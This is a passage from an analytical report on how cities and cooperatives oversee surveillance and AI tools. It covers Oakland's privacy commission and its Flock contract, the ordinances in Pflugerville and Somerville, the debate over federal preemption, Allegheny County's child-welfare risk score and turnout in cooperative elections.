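Oakland's law grew out of a fight over the Domain Awareness Center, which began as a federally funded security project for the city's port. City officials planned to extend it across Oakland and combine feeds from cameras, license plate readers and gunshot sensors. In 2013 large numbers of privacy campaigners began attending council meetings to oppose the plan. In March 2014 the council confined the center to the port and set up a temporary committee to write its privacy rules. Members of that committee wanted a permanent body, and in January 2016 the council passed Ordinance 13349, which created the Privacy Advisory Commission.

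The commission has nine seats: one for each of the seven council districts, one for the council member elected citywide and one for the mayor. The council gave the commission's advice legal weight through a second ordinance, passed in 2018 and amended in 2021. Under that law, the council may approve a surveillance technology only after considering the commission's recommendation. It must also find that the benefits to residents outweigh the costs and that the city will safeguard civil liberties and civil rights.

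The first half of this rule is easy to enforce, because anyone can check whether the commission made a recommendation before the vote. The second half is much harder to enforce, because the council makes the finding itself and the law sets no method for weighing a recovered car against a record of where thousands of innocent people drove. Still, the council must at least claim that the benefits are greater, and opponents can ask for the evidence. The ordinance also has an exception for emergencies. According to Pandey and Saxena, its own organizers immediately saw this as a way for departments to get around it.

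Much of the commission's work is routine. In April 2026, for example, it reviewed a police tool that apparently lets officers see that communications took place but not their content. Members asked how much data the tool generates, how often officers use it and who authorizes its use. They then sent the report to the council with a favorable recommendation that repeated the ordinance's test word for word, according to draft minutes of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026). The police agreed to add a statement that they had found no violations of the city's surveillance policy, so the check relied on their own findings.

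### The documents the commission did not get

A commission that depends on departments for its information has little to review when they don't cooperate. In 2021 Secure Justice, a non-profit led by Brian Hofer, the commission's chair at the time, sued the city, alleging that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the surveillance ordinance by failing to provide documents the commission had requested.

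Public reporting that Pandey and Saxena draw on described Oakland's commission as nine volunteers with no full-time staff to collect information from departments and hold them to the rules. The ordinance depends on somebody noticing when a report is late or incomplete, and in Oakland the people responsible for this also had other jobs. An advocacy group then had to enforce the rules. Pandey and Saxena also point out that Oakland's official records count the acquisitions the commission reviewed but leave out the lawsuit, so someone who read only those records would think the system was working well.

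Supporters of ordinances can fairly reply that the right to sue worked as intended, because the commission would have had no recourse without it. But a lawsuit takes money and patience, and most towns don't have a group like Secure Justice to bring one. Paying one or two full-time staff would probably have been a cheaper way to get the documents.

### The 2025 vote on Flock

The biggest test of Oakland's system came in autumn 2025, when the police asked for a two-year contract with Flock Safety, the company that already ran the city's license plate readers. In October the commission voted 4–2 to reject the proposal, citing data-sharing risks and doubts about whether the vendor could protect sensitive information, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). The police replied that they had kept agencies outside California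 from accessing their Flock data since they began using the cameras in 2024.

In November two commissioners resigned, and one of them, Hofer, then sued the city, as Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company* recounts. His new suit alleged that the police had failed to follow the city's rules, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025). The next day a council committee split 2–2 on the contract, which kept it from advancing.

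The contract came back within a month. Another committee sent it to the full council, which approved it 7–1 on December 16 after a four-hour discussion (Hoodline's *Oakland City Council Approves $2M Contract with Flock Safety Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025)). Carroll Fife cast the only vote against it. One resident complained in written comments to the City of Oakland that the council was bypassing the democratic process by acting at a special meeting just before the holidays on a contract that both the commission and a committee had turned down.

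The council followed the order of steps the ordinance sets out. It received the commission's recommendation, considered it and decided otherwise by a vote of 7–1. People who think an elected body should have the last word have little reason to object to that. Residents who had hoped the commission could stop a technology learned that it lacked that power.

But the council added conditions that seem to respond to the commission's objections. Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network* lists a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities or for out-of-state investigations of reproductive or gender-related care, a "two-key" approval for any new data sharing, and quarterly independent audits. The city must also ask for competing bids within 18 months. Data sharing was the commission's main complaint, so its review probably helped shape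 the contract, although the deadlocked committee and the residents who packed the November hearing were pushing in the same direction. The deal also allows up to 40 pan-tilt-zoom cameras on top of about 290 license plate readers, and lets private owners connect their own cameras.

### The commission in 2026

The commission kept meeting after the vote, with fewer members. Before the resignations, the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) for September listed seven members and two vacancies. Draft minutes from June 2026 list five members at roll call, the fewest that make a majority of the nine seats (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026). Two of the five had joined since September. The only earlier minutes they approved that evening were from April, so the commission probably did not meet in May.

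In July 2026 an Oakland council committee took up a police proposal on surveillance technology that residents said would widen the reasons for which officers may search license plate data. One opponent of the system wrote to the city that its 290 cameras had scanned more than 638 million plates in 2025, or about 6,000 per camera per day, which gives a sense of how much five or so volunteers have to oversee. The proposal also shows why a single approval isn't enough, since the council had spent months debating limits on the system's use and was considering looser ones seven months after the vote.

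### From surveillance to AI

License plate readers are an easy case for a surveillance ordinance because a camera is plainly a surveillance device. Allegheny County's risk score is a harder case because, as presenters explained at community meetings, the tool only used data the county already held. A law written for devices that watch people might not cover software that sorts existing records, even though the software can affect a family more than a camera can.

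Several cities passed new surveillance rules in 2026, and the rules vary considerably in scope. In Urbana, Illinois, an August ordinance requires council approval for new police technology and databases, according to WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*. Austin's rules cover every city department. In February, its council directed staff to write them in a resolution, the City of Austin's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), which argues that a clear process would better inform policy decisions and increase public trust. Everyone who commented on the resolution at the meeting supported it, although one council member objected to the short notice (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act* (2026)). The ordinance passed 10–0 in April, according to Y'ALL, City Hall (2026), a website that tracks the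 council's votes. It requires a privacy review and then council approval for technologies, new uses and new data sharing (Strategic Partnerships' *Austin adopts TRUST Act as Texas cities split on license plate readers*).

Rollingwood, a small city next to Austin, passed an ordinance in June that includes a privacy impact assessment. The preamble to the City of Rollingwood's *Ordinance No. 2026-06-17-13* (2026) begins with the council's wish to deter crime through surveillance technology and then turns to privacy. A city can therefore use a surveillance ordinance to adopt cameras with public support as well as to resist them.

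The City of Arlington, Texas's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) calls for an inventory of AI systems and an assessment of their risks. But the city manager, an appointed official, approves the systems, so residents who object to one have no public vote to attend. The manager's approval is probably enough for software that summarizes meeting notes. Supporters of ordinances would want elected council members to vote on anything that affects a resident's freedom, home or benefits.

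### Pflugerville's SAFE Act

Pflugerville, a suburb of Austin, got its rules after its own controls failed. The police had used Flock's license plate readers since 2020, and their policy allowed access only to approved partner agencies. In 2026 a resident obtained the system's records through a public information request. Councilmember Jonathan Coffman said the records showed that in six months, 459 outside organizations had made nearly 1.6 million searches that included Pflugerville's cameras. Flock's website listed 78 organizations with access. Coffman said a staff investigation found that the city had set the system to block statewide and national sharing, but the sharing happened anyway. The council voted unanimously to end the contract, and the city covered 28 cameras (FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas*).

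Most of the searches that "included" Pflugerville probably covered many cities' cameras at once, so few of the officers may have been interested in Pflugerville itself. That would not reassure a resident who had relied on the city's word that outsiders could not search its cameras.

In October, Pflugerville's city council passed the SAFE (secure, accountable, fair and explainable) Act, which covers AI, surveillance tools and the sharing of city data, according to *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance* (Leh, 2026). The city had said that summer that the policy would set standards for protecting city data, pair "accountable human judgment" with whatever a tool produces, and require public transparency and council approval for high-risk systems such as license plate readers. The council had already adopted a first set of standards by resolution and planned to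 refine them and involve residents, according to Govly, which summarizes public meetings by machine.

This approach depends on which systems count as high-risk. License plate readers do, because the city named them. A program that ranks building inspections or flags suspicious benefit claims could be classified either way, and if staff decide it is not high-risk, the council never votes on it.

Some evidence supports the requirement of human judgment. Pandey and Saxena cite a study of Allegheny County which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. Staff who could overrule it reduced the disparity to 9 percent. Those workers had training and the authority to disagree, and a rule that requires human review without either may achieve much less.

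The city's description of its plans did not include an outright ban, a board of residents or a right to sue. Pflugerville had considered some of these. In January its charter review commission discussed requiring warrants, limiting facial recognition and forbidding vendors to train their products on city data, according to Citizen Portal's *Commission backs charter-level language on data privacy, surveillance and AI* (2026). In May the reviewers recommended a technology and surveillance oversight board to advise the council, according to the site's *Charter reviewers recommend a technology and surveillance oversight board* (2026). Putting such rules in the charter would have made them harder for a later council to drop. Both accounts are AI-written summaries of meetings, so some details may be wrong.

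### Somerville's draft

*Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use* (Cortez, 2026) describes a draft ordinance that Somerville's councilors introduced in November 2026. It would regulate the city's own use of AI and ban two uses completely, AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions. A volunteer commission with five members can enforce a ban more easily than a complicated rule, because nobody has to read an impact report or judge an error rate. But a ban treats a good tool the same as a bad one, and a council has to know in advance which uses it wants to rule out.

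Both bans make sense because courts and prosecutors rely on police reports as an officer's own account of what happened, and a housing decision can leave someone homeless. The effect of the police-report ban will depend largely on how the final text treats an officer who edits a machine's draft. The ordinance would not cover private companies, so a landlord in Somerville could still screen tenants with software that the city could not use to allocate housing.

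Somerville's 2019 ordinance banning face surveillance makes it unlawful for the city to obtain or use a face surveillance system, or to use information obtained from one (City of Somerville, 2019). Because the ban covers information, a detective may not ask another agency to run the search for him. The ordinance treats contractors and vendors as part of the city, and it forbids the use of the resulting evidence in trials and hearings under the city's jurisdiction. A city has little power over state courts, but officers have less reason to run a search if they may not use the result.

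North Adams, a small city in western Massachusetts, also has a draft ordinance on AI use in public systems. Council President Ashley Shade combined language from other communities' ordinances over more than a year. She called the draft a starting point because she could find no existing law like it (iBerkshires' *North Adams Looks to Regulate AI Use in Public Systems*). Councils can borrow from each other because, unlike cooperatives, they already have similar powers and procedures.

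### The "right to AI"

Rashid Mushkani, a researcher at the Université de Montréal and the AI institute Mila, makes a more ambitious case for city control. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "right to AI" for the systems that cities use to map, score and redesign public space. This is a right to certain procedures when such a system is used in a public decision, rather than a right to use AI services. Each entitlement creates a duty for the city, which must disclose the system, keep documents that residents can understand, and provide a way to challenge the system's results that can lead the city to pause or withdraw it.

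Mushkani also wants standing groups of residents, which he calls deliberative cells, each keeping a public record of which qualities the city can reasonably measure and which remain in dispute. His own studies in Montréal support keeping such a record. Twelve residents rated photographs of twenty streets and agreed more about visible features than about whether a street felt inclusive. Discussion narrowed the gap but did not close it. In another test, residents compared 2,100 pairs of images of public spaces, one from a standard image generator and the other from a version he had tuned to residents' preferences. They preferred the tuned version in 700 pairs and the standard one in 300, and were neutral on 1,100.

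A vendor could truthfully report that residents with a preference chose its product 70 percent of the time, even if only a third of all comparisons favored it and in more than half nobody had a preference. An ordinance that asks whether benefits outweigh costs could have the same problem, because the answer depends on how a city counts undecided people. Mushkani would have the city publish the disagreement, broken down by group, instead of an average.

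The proposal has not had a test as strong as Oakland's. It concerns planning tools, which do less harm than police tools when they go wrong. Its deliberative cells can recommend that the city pause a system, which puts them in a position close to that of Oakland's commission in December 2025. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Mushkani argues that residents should hold real decision-making authority at set points. The cells would also need staff, as would Oakland's commission.

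### What a contract can add

An ordinance mostly governs the city's own departments, while the vendor runs the software. Pflugerville's police had a proper policy and apparently the right settings, but the company's system behaved differently. To control how the software behaves, a city needs to put enforceable duties in the vendor's contract.

Access for audits is the most valuable of these. Pflugerville learned about the outside searches from a resident's request, six years after it began using the cameras. A contract can give the city complete access logs routinely and let an independent expert test whether the settings work. Oakland's quarterly audits do some of this and give its commission evidence that doesn't come from the police. The Austin Technology Commission, an advisory body, has proposed independent audits for Austin and proof that vendors have deleted data when they should.

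Limits on use are stronger in a contract than in a policy because a contract can bind the vendor. A city can forbid a vendor to sell the city's data, share it with other customers or train products on it. Oakland's contract also has a two-key rule, which presumably requires two people to approve any new sharing.

Notice of updates matters more for AI than for most equipment, because the vendor can change the product after the council has approved it. Austin's ordinance requires approval for new uses, but the city can apply that rule only if it learns that the product has changed. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis, recommends clauses on updates, renewed approval and automatic expiry. A vendor would then have to announce a significant change in advance, and the city could test the new version before its staff used it on anyone. The reported conditions in Oakland's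 contract do not cover updates.

A contract's end date gives a city leverage but also puts it under time pressure. Berkeley's council took no action on a proposed Flock contract in March 2026 and planned to return to it in June. Because the existing contract was due to expire in July, the city added a special meeting in May. Before that meeting, the city's police oversight board considered a draft memorandum on flaws in the procurement process, dependence on the vendor and the availability of competing products (City of Berkeley (2026)). Oakland's requirement to seek bids within 18 months seems meant to avoid this kind of rush, since it leaves about six months of a two-year contract to switch vendors.

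Usually only the city can enforce its contract with a company, so residents have to persuade the officials who signed it to act. A single city also has limited bargaining power with a company that has many other customers. Flock said it had signed 800 contracts in 2025, so any one city's threat to leave is fairly weak. A city can strengthen its position by passing an ordinance that forbids departments to sign contracts without certain clauses. Officials then have no authority to give up those clauses in negotiations, and residents can go to court if a department signs anyway.

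## The case that local bodies cannot oversee AI

A cooperative or a city council can oversee an AI tool only if it knows enough to judge the tool and has enough power to act on that judgment. Some skeptics doubt that local bodies know enough. They would leave oversight to developers and national regulators, who have the models, the test results and the engineers, and they expect a mass of local rules to add cost without making anyone safer. Other skeptics doubt that local bodies have enough power, because they think public agencies invite comments, record them and go ahead as planned. The first group mostly wants fewer local rules, while the second wants residents to be able to stop a project.

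### Leaving oversight to developers and national regulators

A vendor sells the same product to hundreds of cities, so a fault affects all of them, but each city sees only a little of the evidence. Suppose a license plate reader makes a serious error once in every 10,000 searches, and a town runs 2,000 searches a year. The town will see about one such error every five years and will probably blame bad luck. A national body that collected reports from 300 such towns would see about sixty a year, and might notice that most of them involved one state's plate design, which the vendor could then fix the product to handle.

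Local review also repeats work. Allegheny County spent $1,185,424 developing its child-welfare algorithm, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). About a third of that, $405,424, paid for two outside evaluations. If a hundred counties each evaluated the same tool at that price, they would spend about $40 million, partly to learn the same things. Vendors would have to answer a hundred sets of questions, and small companies, unlike large ones, often can't hire people to do that.

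In the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump argued that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and that start-ups find it especially hard to comply. He also objected to state laws that affect business beyond the state's borders. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress for a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard. It would bar states from regulating the development of AI, on the grounds that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. Existing regulators with expertise in their sectors would supervise applications, alongside industry-led standards, and Congress would not create a new rulemaking body.

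Free-market think tanks have argued similarly. The Cato Institute considers AI almost always a matter of interstate commerce and therefore a federal issue. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a group of organizations asked Congress to override some state AI laws temporarily while it writes a lasting framework. Some state legislators, in turn, want to restrain cities. In *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), the Local Solutions Support Center counted twelve bills to do so in nine states by late April.

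The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The remaining $39 billion or so would come from other savings, such as cheaper government purchasing. In another estimate, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, put the total at no more than $269 billion, with $65 billion from purchasing and up to $204 billion from taxes. The tax figure is nearly three times as large in the $600 billion estimate, so the total depends mostly on how much faster CCIA assumes AI will spread with fewer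 rules. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

Even supporters of cooperatives accept part of the argument about scale. In *Cooperative AI?*, Scholz and Tortorici acknowledge that the resources AI requires keep most cooperatives out of the field.

### Who checks how a town uses a sound model

The White House framework would leave states free to govern their own use of AI, including what they buy and how they use it in law enforcement and public education. Trump's order makes a similar exception for "State government procurement and use of AI." Both texts name states rather than cities, but the exceptions would mean little if they left out local governments, which run most American police forces and schools. Most local oversight today covers government's own use of AI, because surveillance ordinances govern what a city's own departments do. The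 patchwork argument applies much more directly to rules for private companies, such as a city ban on software that screens tenants.

A 2025 Senate version of a moratorium went further and applied broadly to all state and local AI laws, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank. The Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1. The Institute for Law & AI objected that the moratorium would have wiped out nearly all targeted state regulation of AI and "replaced it with nothing."

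This objection is a serious problem for people who favor national oversight for its expertise. If cities should stand back because a national regulator would have engineers and access to the models, that regulator has to exist and has to cover the tools cities use. Broadband Breakfast reports that the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The first version of Allegheny County's tool was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that runs on an ordinary computer, so a regulator of the largest models would have had no reason to look at it. Dedyaev describes centralized federal oversight bodies and rules for high-risk systems, but those mainly concern federal agencies.

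People can also use a good model in harmful ways. Certification by a national laboratory that a camera reads plates accurately would not have helped Oklahoma City deal with two cases of misuse by police officers, or helped Pflugerville discover that outside agencies were searching its cameras. Somebody has to check who uses the system and why, and that information is local. Even the national count of errors in the example above depends on local checks, since the vendor learns of a misread plate only if an officer notices and reports it.

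In American drug regulation, the federal Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a drug, and state boards license the doctors who prescribe it. Hung (2026), a law article that opens with a city ordinance against facial recognition, takes a middle position on AI. It proposes federal baselines and conditional preemption, which usually means that states can keep regulating as long as they meet the federal standard.

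Scholars at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) offer a useful test for dividing the work. They say differences between state laws are not usually enough to justify preemption. The industry must form a truly national market, in which the savings from scale outweigh the benefits of local choice. License plate recognition software probably passes, because building a different version for each town would be wasteful. Decisions about where the cameras go, how long the police keep the data and who may search it probably don't. Flock already let Pflugerville choose its own sharing settings, so letting other towns do the same would cost the company little, provided the settings worked.

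By the same test, people who hold the patchwork view should change their minds if local reviewers regularly found serious faults that vendors and national regulators had missed, and cities with strict rules paid about as much for the same product as cities without them. The prices would be fairly easy to compare, because city contracts are usually public records.

In Pflugerville, Flock held the search records, as these skeptics would expect, but it took a resident's request to reveal how many outside organizations were searching the city's cameras. This is one case, and a national auditor with access to the logs might have found the same problem in every Flock city at once.

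### How an agency can record an objection and ignore it

A better division of work would not reassure the other group of skeptics. Pandey and Saxena, who compared Allegheny County with Detroit and Oakland, start from a survey of more than 80 papers on public participation in AI. The survey found that most projects only consult people, without changing who makes the decision. Researchers have complained about this for years and suggested better methods, and Pandey and Saxena wanted to know why it persists.

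Their answer is the "legibility trap", an idea they take from the political scientist James Scott. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott argued that governments simplify the things they govern to administer them. A state forester, for example, might count the timber in a wood and ignore the plants and animals that people nearby live on.

An agency that has to show it consulted the public can show only what it has recorded. It decides what to record before anyone has spoken, when it writes the procurement papers, the ethics template or the reporting format. Residents' comments then have to fit those categories. Attendance figures and worries about data security fit, but a demand that the agency not use the tool at all does not, because the process assumes that there will be a tool. The demand either becomes one "concern" on a list or drops out of the record.

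On this account, officials can listen sincerely and still send their superiors a report that has no place to record a refusal. A more detailed form doesn't help, because it sorts comments into narrower categories of the same kind. Pandey and Saxena think legal duties to consult can fail in the same way, because an agency has to prove that it complied and will collect whatever counts as proof.

They also argue that the process harms participants. Drawing on the philosopher Kelly Oliver, they say that someone who keeps testifying and never gets a real answer gradually loses the sense of being a citizen whom officials must address. They want agencies to treat a failure to respond as a fault to correct. The evidence for this harm is much thinner than for the rest of their argument, and consists largely of one Detroit organizer saying, after years of campaigning, that she was "beyond exhausted."

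### What the two researchers read

The study covers 22 documents, including contracts, police policies, evaluations, ordinances and minutes. Eight are from Allegheny County and seven each are from Detroit and Oakland. Pandey and Saxena used critical discourse analysis, which treats the wording of a text as evidence of who holds power. They looked at whether residents appear in quotations, in paraphrase, as a number or not at all, and where in a document they appear. They also examined how officials describe residents' contributions and justify decisions, and what residents said elsewhere that the document leaves out.

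They apply this to Allegheny County's sentence about community engagement and its six meetings. The county is the subject, and the sentence gives the number of meetings as the only measure of engagement and leaves out what anybody said at them.

Pandey did the primary coding, and Saxena independently coded all 22 documents. They settled their differences by discussion and published no statistic on how often they agreed, which is normal in this tradition of research. Most of their disagreements were about where to draw the line between the words a document uses for residents' input and the input it omits, which is unfortunate because the omissions are the main evidence for the trap.

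The researchers say they included one document by a community group for each case, to compare with the official version. Their list has one for Detroit and one for Oakland, but all eight Allegheny documents come from the county or from people it hired. The evidence of what Allegheny officials left out comes from research outside the 22 documents.

### Allegheny County's risk score

When somebody in Allegheny County reports a child at risk, a call screener takes the details and the county decides whether to investigate. State law requires it to investigate some reports. Staff have discretion over the rest, which include reports of neglect, truancy and drug use by parents, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). In 2017, about three quarters of reports (11,751 of 15,768) were discretionary.

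The staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The first version used more than 100 facts about each child, drawn from 21 sources of county data. It estimated how likely a court was to place the child in care within two years if the county investigated, and how likely someone was to report the child again if it did not. Each estimate became a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw the highest score of any child on the report. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the score is meant to support the staff's judgment, not replace it.

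Allegheny County took more care than most. It hired researchers from New Zealand and the United States in an open competition, commissioned an ethics review before the launch and paid for evaluations afterward. The designers found that staff had been turning away one in four of the children whom the tool would have flagged for investigation, while investigating 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases. When the county discovered that it had overstated the tool's accuracy, it published a lower figure of 70 percent. This is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a child who later goes into care than to one who doesn't, and random scoring would get 50 percent. According to the developers' own page, the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Stanford researchers found in 2019 that the tool improved the identification of children who needed services and was associated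 with a modest fall in racial disparities in which cases were opened.

Parents had little part in any of this. The county held three early meetings with outside stakeholders and funders, then three open ones, to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU. Pandey and Saxena cite the county's count of six meetings but don't mention that three were open. This weakens their case a little, since a parent could have gone to one. But the county says the open meetings covered the work to date, the timetable and the results, and doesn't list whether to score families at all among the topics.

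The tool draws on publicly funded mental health and drug treatment records and on bookings at the county jail. A family that pays for private treatment leaves no such record, so critics say the tool's risk scores partly measure poverty. Many parents would probably have wanted to discuss this. Pandey and Saxena report that the objection came up in a 2019 study of affected families and communities, but that no official document mentions the county considering or rejecting it. Two of the study's five authors, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, also helped design the tool. These two designers therefore knew about the objection by then, but the study came out about three years after the launch, too late to influence the original decision.

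The county did respond to objections about race, because it could measure the problem. It left race out of the model after finding that including it made the score no more accurate, and acknowledged that other factors, such as criminal history, are correlated with race. It also recommended continued monitoring for disparities. The objection about poverty cannot be measured in the same way, because it is about whether the county should predict maltreatment from this kind of data at all. The ethics reviewers, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, instead saw "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure." By that standard, the county could answer any objection by making the score more accurate.

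The tool's later history also fits the argument. The county rebuilt it in 2018 and attributes the improvements to the two outside evaluations and to experience using it. The county also gave staff a way to report scores that look wrong, but its published list of safeguards includes no equivalent for parents. It says feedback from community meetings influenced the project throughout, but its answer gives no example of a resulting change.

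### How far the legibility argument reaches

Three cases can show that the trap exists but not how common it is. Pandey and Saxena reply that they deliberately chose cases that differ from each other and that Scott's theory applies to governments in general. That is a fair defense of the method, but it doesn't support their stronger claim that the trap appears wherever their three conditions hold. To support that claim, they would need to look for cases where the conditions hold and residents got their way anyway. All three places are American and had organized opposition, and they say they have not tested the idea elsewhere.

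An official who hears an angry parent at a meeting may drop a feature the next morning without recording why, and a study of documents would miss the parent's influence. The study used documents rather than interviews to examine what happens to participation once it is on paper, and that choice makes sense for that purpose. But showing that residents had no effect would require comparing what the agency planned before a meeting with what it did afterward.

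Oakland is a difficult case for the theory. The paper grants that the city partly escaped the trap, because its ordinance binds the council and puts the burden of proof on the department, but argues that the trap merely moved, since the dispute became about whether the city would obey its own law. This is partly true, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. An agency that ignores residents counts as evidence of the trap, and a law that makes the agency listen can still be treated as a partial escape from a trap that has moved elsewhere.

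They say a single case would prove them wrong, one in which a well-designed process of working with residents gave the community real control over a public AI system without any legal authority behind it. They found none in the research they reviewed. An effective ordinance would not refute them, because it has legal authority. They advise policymakers to pass laws with the features of Oakland's, pay for independent review and publish demands not to deploy. Their argument is therefore mainly a warning against workshops and advisory meetings with no legal force, and supporters of binding ordinances can accept most of it.

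The difficulty residents have in getting a refusal on the record is also a reason not to move oversight to Washington. A federal agency would have to document its consultations too, and it would set the categories for the whole country at once. Residents who wanted to refuse a tool would face the same difficulty, and they would be farther from the people keeping the record.

Allegheny County may have come closest to a counterexample with a later project, Hello Baby, which uses data to find families with newborns who might want support. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020), the county discussed the project with groups of families and professionals from 2017 and incorporated all of their input. The discussions were about how comfortable people were with the ways the county would use their data. This process was better than the one for the screening tool, and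 people could object to particular uses. But Hello Baby would count against the theory only if the county gave up something that the families had turned down.

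## How many members take part

Members of a cooperative have the legal authority that families in Allegheny County lacked. They elect the board, which can cancel a contract or switch off a tool. Yet most members of most large cooperatives never vote. How much this weakens the case for member ownership depends partly on whether "participation" means joining, using the service, voting or helping to govern.

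### Four ways of counting members

Joining may involve no decision at all. The United States has about 900 rural electric cooperatives, and a household normally becomes a member by opening an account. Many members don't know they are members, according to ILSR's *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016). (ILSR is the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for local control of energy.)

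More people use a cooperative than belong to it. Smith (2026) notes in *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives* that electric cooperatives provide power to 42 million people. These cooperatives often assign votes by meter, in which case four people who share a duplex and a meter have one vote between them, while a business with several meters may have several votes. The gap is much wider at READ-COOP, which has about a thousand accounts for every member.

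Far more members of the New Hampshire Electric Cooperative voted in its 2026 board election than came to its annual meeting. Six people stood for three seats, and the leading candidate got 3,845 votes. A little over 150 members came to the meeting, according to the cooperative's *Board of Directors* page, so the leading candidate got roughly 25 votes for each member who attended.

Asking members whether they take part is an unreliable way to measure participation. The Kauai Island Utility Cooperative in Hawaii found in its surveys that more members claimed to have voted than actually had.

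### Turnout in electric cooperatives

The usual figure for turnout comes from ILSR, which obtained voting data for 2006 to 2011 from the US Department of Agriculture. More than 70 percent of the cooperatives had turnout below 10 percent in their board elections, though ILSR does not state how many cooperatives it counted. The data probably come from the report form for local cooperatives that borrow from the department. USDA's *Bulletin 1717B-2* describes this form, which has a part on annual meetings and boards. If so, ILSR's numbers leave out cooperatives without federal loans and depend on what each cooperative reported about itself.

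Nobody seems to have repeated the count since. Smith still relies on it ten years later, but she describes the figure as 70 percent of elections, while ILSR counted cooperatives. She compares it with off-year municipal elections, where turnout is often at least 20 percent.

Participation varies widely around the national figure. Kauai averaged 31 percent, Farmer's Electric in Iowa 17 percent, Roanoke Electric in North Carolina 4 percent and Jackson Energy in Kentucky just under 3 percent. ILSR found that small, remote cooperatives typically get 20 to 30 percent, while those around cities often get less than 5 percent.

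Citizens Electric in Missouri regularly reported turnout of more than 90 percent, possibly because of its rules on proxy voting, in which one person casts another's vote. If a member had ever used a proxy and did not return a ballot, a committee of the board could vote in that member's name. Turnout figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing who filled in the ballots.

More recent figures are available for individual cooperatives. Pedernales Electric Cooperative, in central Texas, elects its directors by district. Its figures below, from Community Impact (2017) and PEC (2026), cover the two districts that voted in each year. The figures for La Plata Electric Association, in southwest Colorado, come from the Pagosa Daily Post's *LPEA Announces Board Election Results* and LPEA (2026).

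| | Eligible members | Ballots | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedernales, 2017 | 71,095 | 6,201 | 8.7% |
| Pedernales, 2026 | not given | not given | about 7.3% |
| La Plata, 2025 | 37,384 | 9,446 | 25.3% |
| La Plata, 2026 | 37,748 | 7,937 | 21.0% |

Two cooperatives are too few to generalize from, and their turnout is probably higher than normal because both have had public fights over their boards. A representative of the company that collected the Pedernales ballots in 2017 called the 8.7 percent turnout "very good" compared with other cooperatives nationwide. Pedernales was his company's client, but he had seen many of these elections.

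Other large cooperatives seem to do no better. ILSR cites research by the Filene Research Institute, which studies credit unions, and others that found that 1 to 5 percent of cooperative members worldwide vote. The figure is second-hand and covers very different organizations, but it fits the survey of British consumer cooperatives in which at least 95 percent of members took no part in governance. An organizer who spoke to ILSR anonymously thought turnout in electric cooperatives was similar to turnout at credit unions or REI, the outdoor equipment retailer. READ-COOP's 29 percent attendance looks high by comparison.

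### How 401 people can choose a board

Suppose a cooperative has 10,000 members, turnout is 8 percent and two candidates stand for each seat. Then 800 people vote, and 401 of them, about 4 percent of the members, can decide a seat. If all 800 vote on every seat, the same 401 people can choose the entire board. With three candidates for a seat, 268 votes may be enough to win.

Electing directors by district lowers the number further. The 10,000 members might be split into five districts of 2,000, each with one director. About 160 people would vote in each district, and 81 of them could decide the seat. Three seats make a majority, so 243 voters, or 2.4 percent of the members, could control the board.

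The 2026 Pedernales election was close to the first example. Carlos St. James won one seat with 55.1 percent of the vote, and Mark Ekrut kept his with 53 percent. If turnout was about the same in both districts, each won with the votes of about 4 percent of the members he represents.

Low turnout also makes a board easier to remove. Suppose the incumbents in the imaginary cooperative usually win by 500 votes to 300. A challenger who wins the votes of 201 members who have never voted will win by one vote. Those members are 2 percent of the membership, and a few volunteers could telephone them all within a week or two, as could a contractor who wanted a friendlier board. Staggered terms slow both kinds of takeover, since only some of the seats come up each year.

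Getting supporters to vote is the hard part. In 2009 Randy Wilson, a folk musician, ran for the board of Jackson Energy, becoming the first person in the cooperative's 71 years to challenge a sitting director. He and his volunteers collected more than 500 signatures to get him on the ballot. He lost by 740 votes to 151, so more than two thirds of the people who signed did not vote for him. Signing a petition in a parking lot takes a minute, but voting meant going to the annual meeting or giving someone else a proxy. The cooperative had collected hundreds of proxies and gave them to members at the meeting to use as they chose.

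### Community networks

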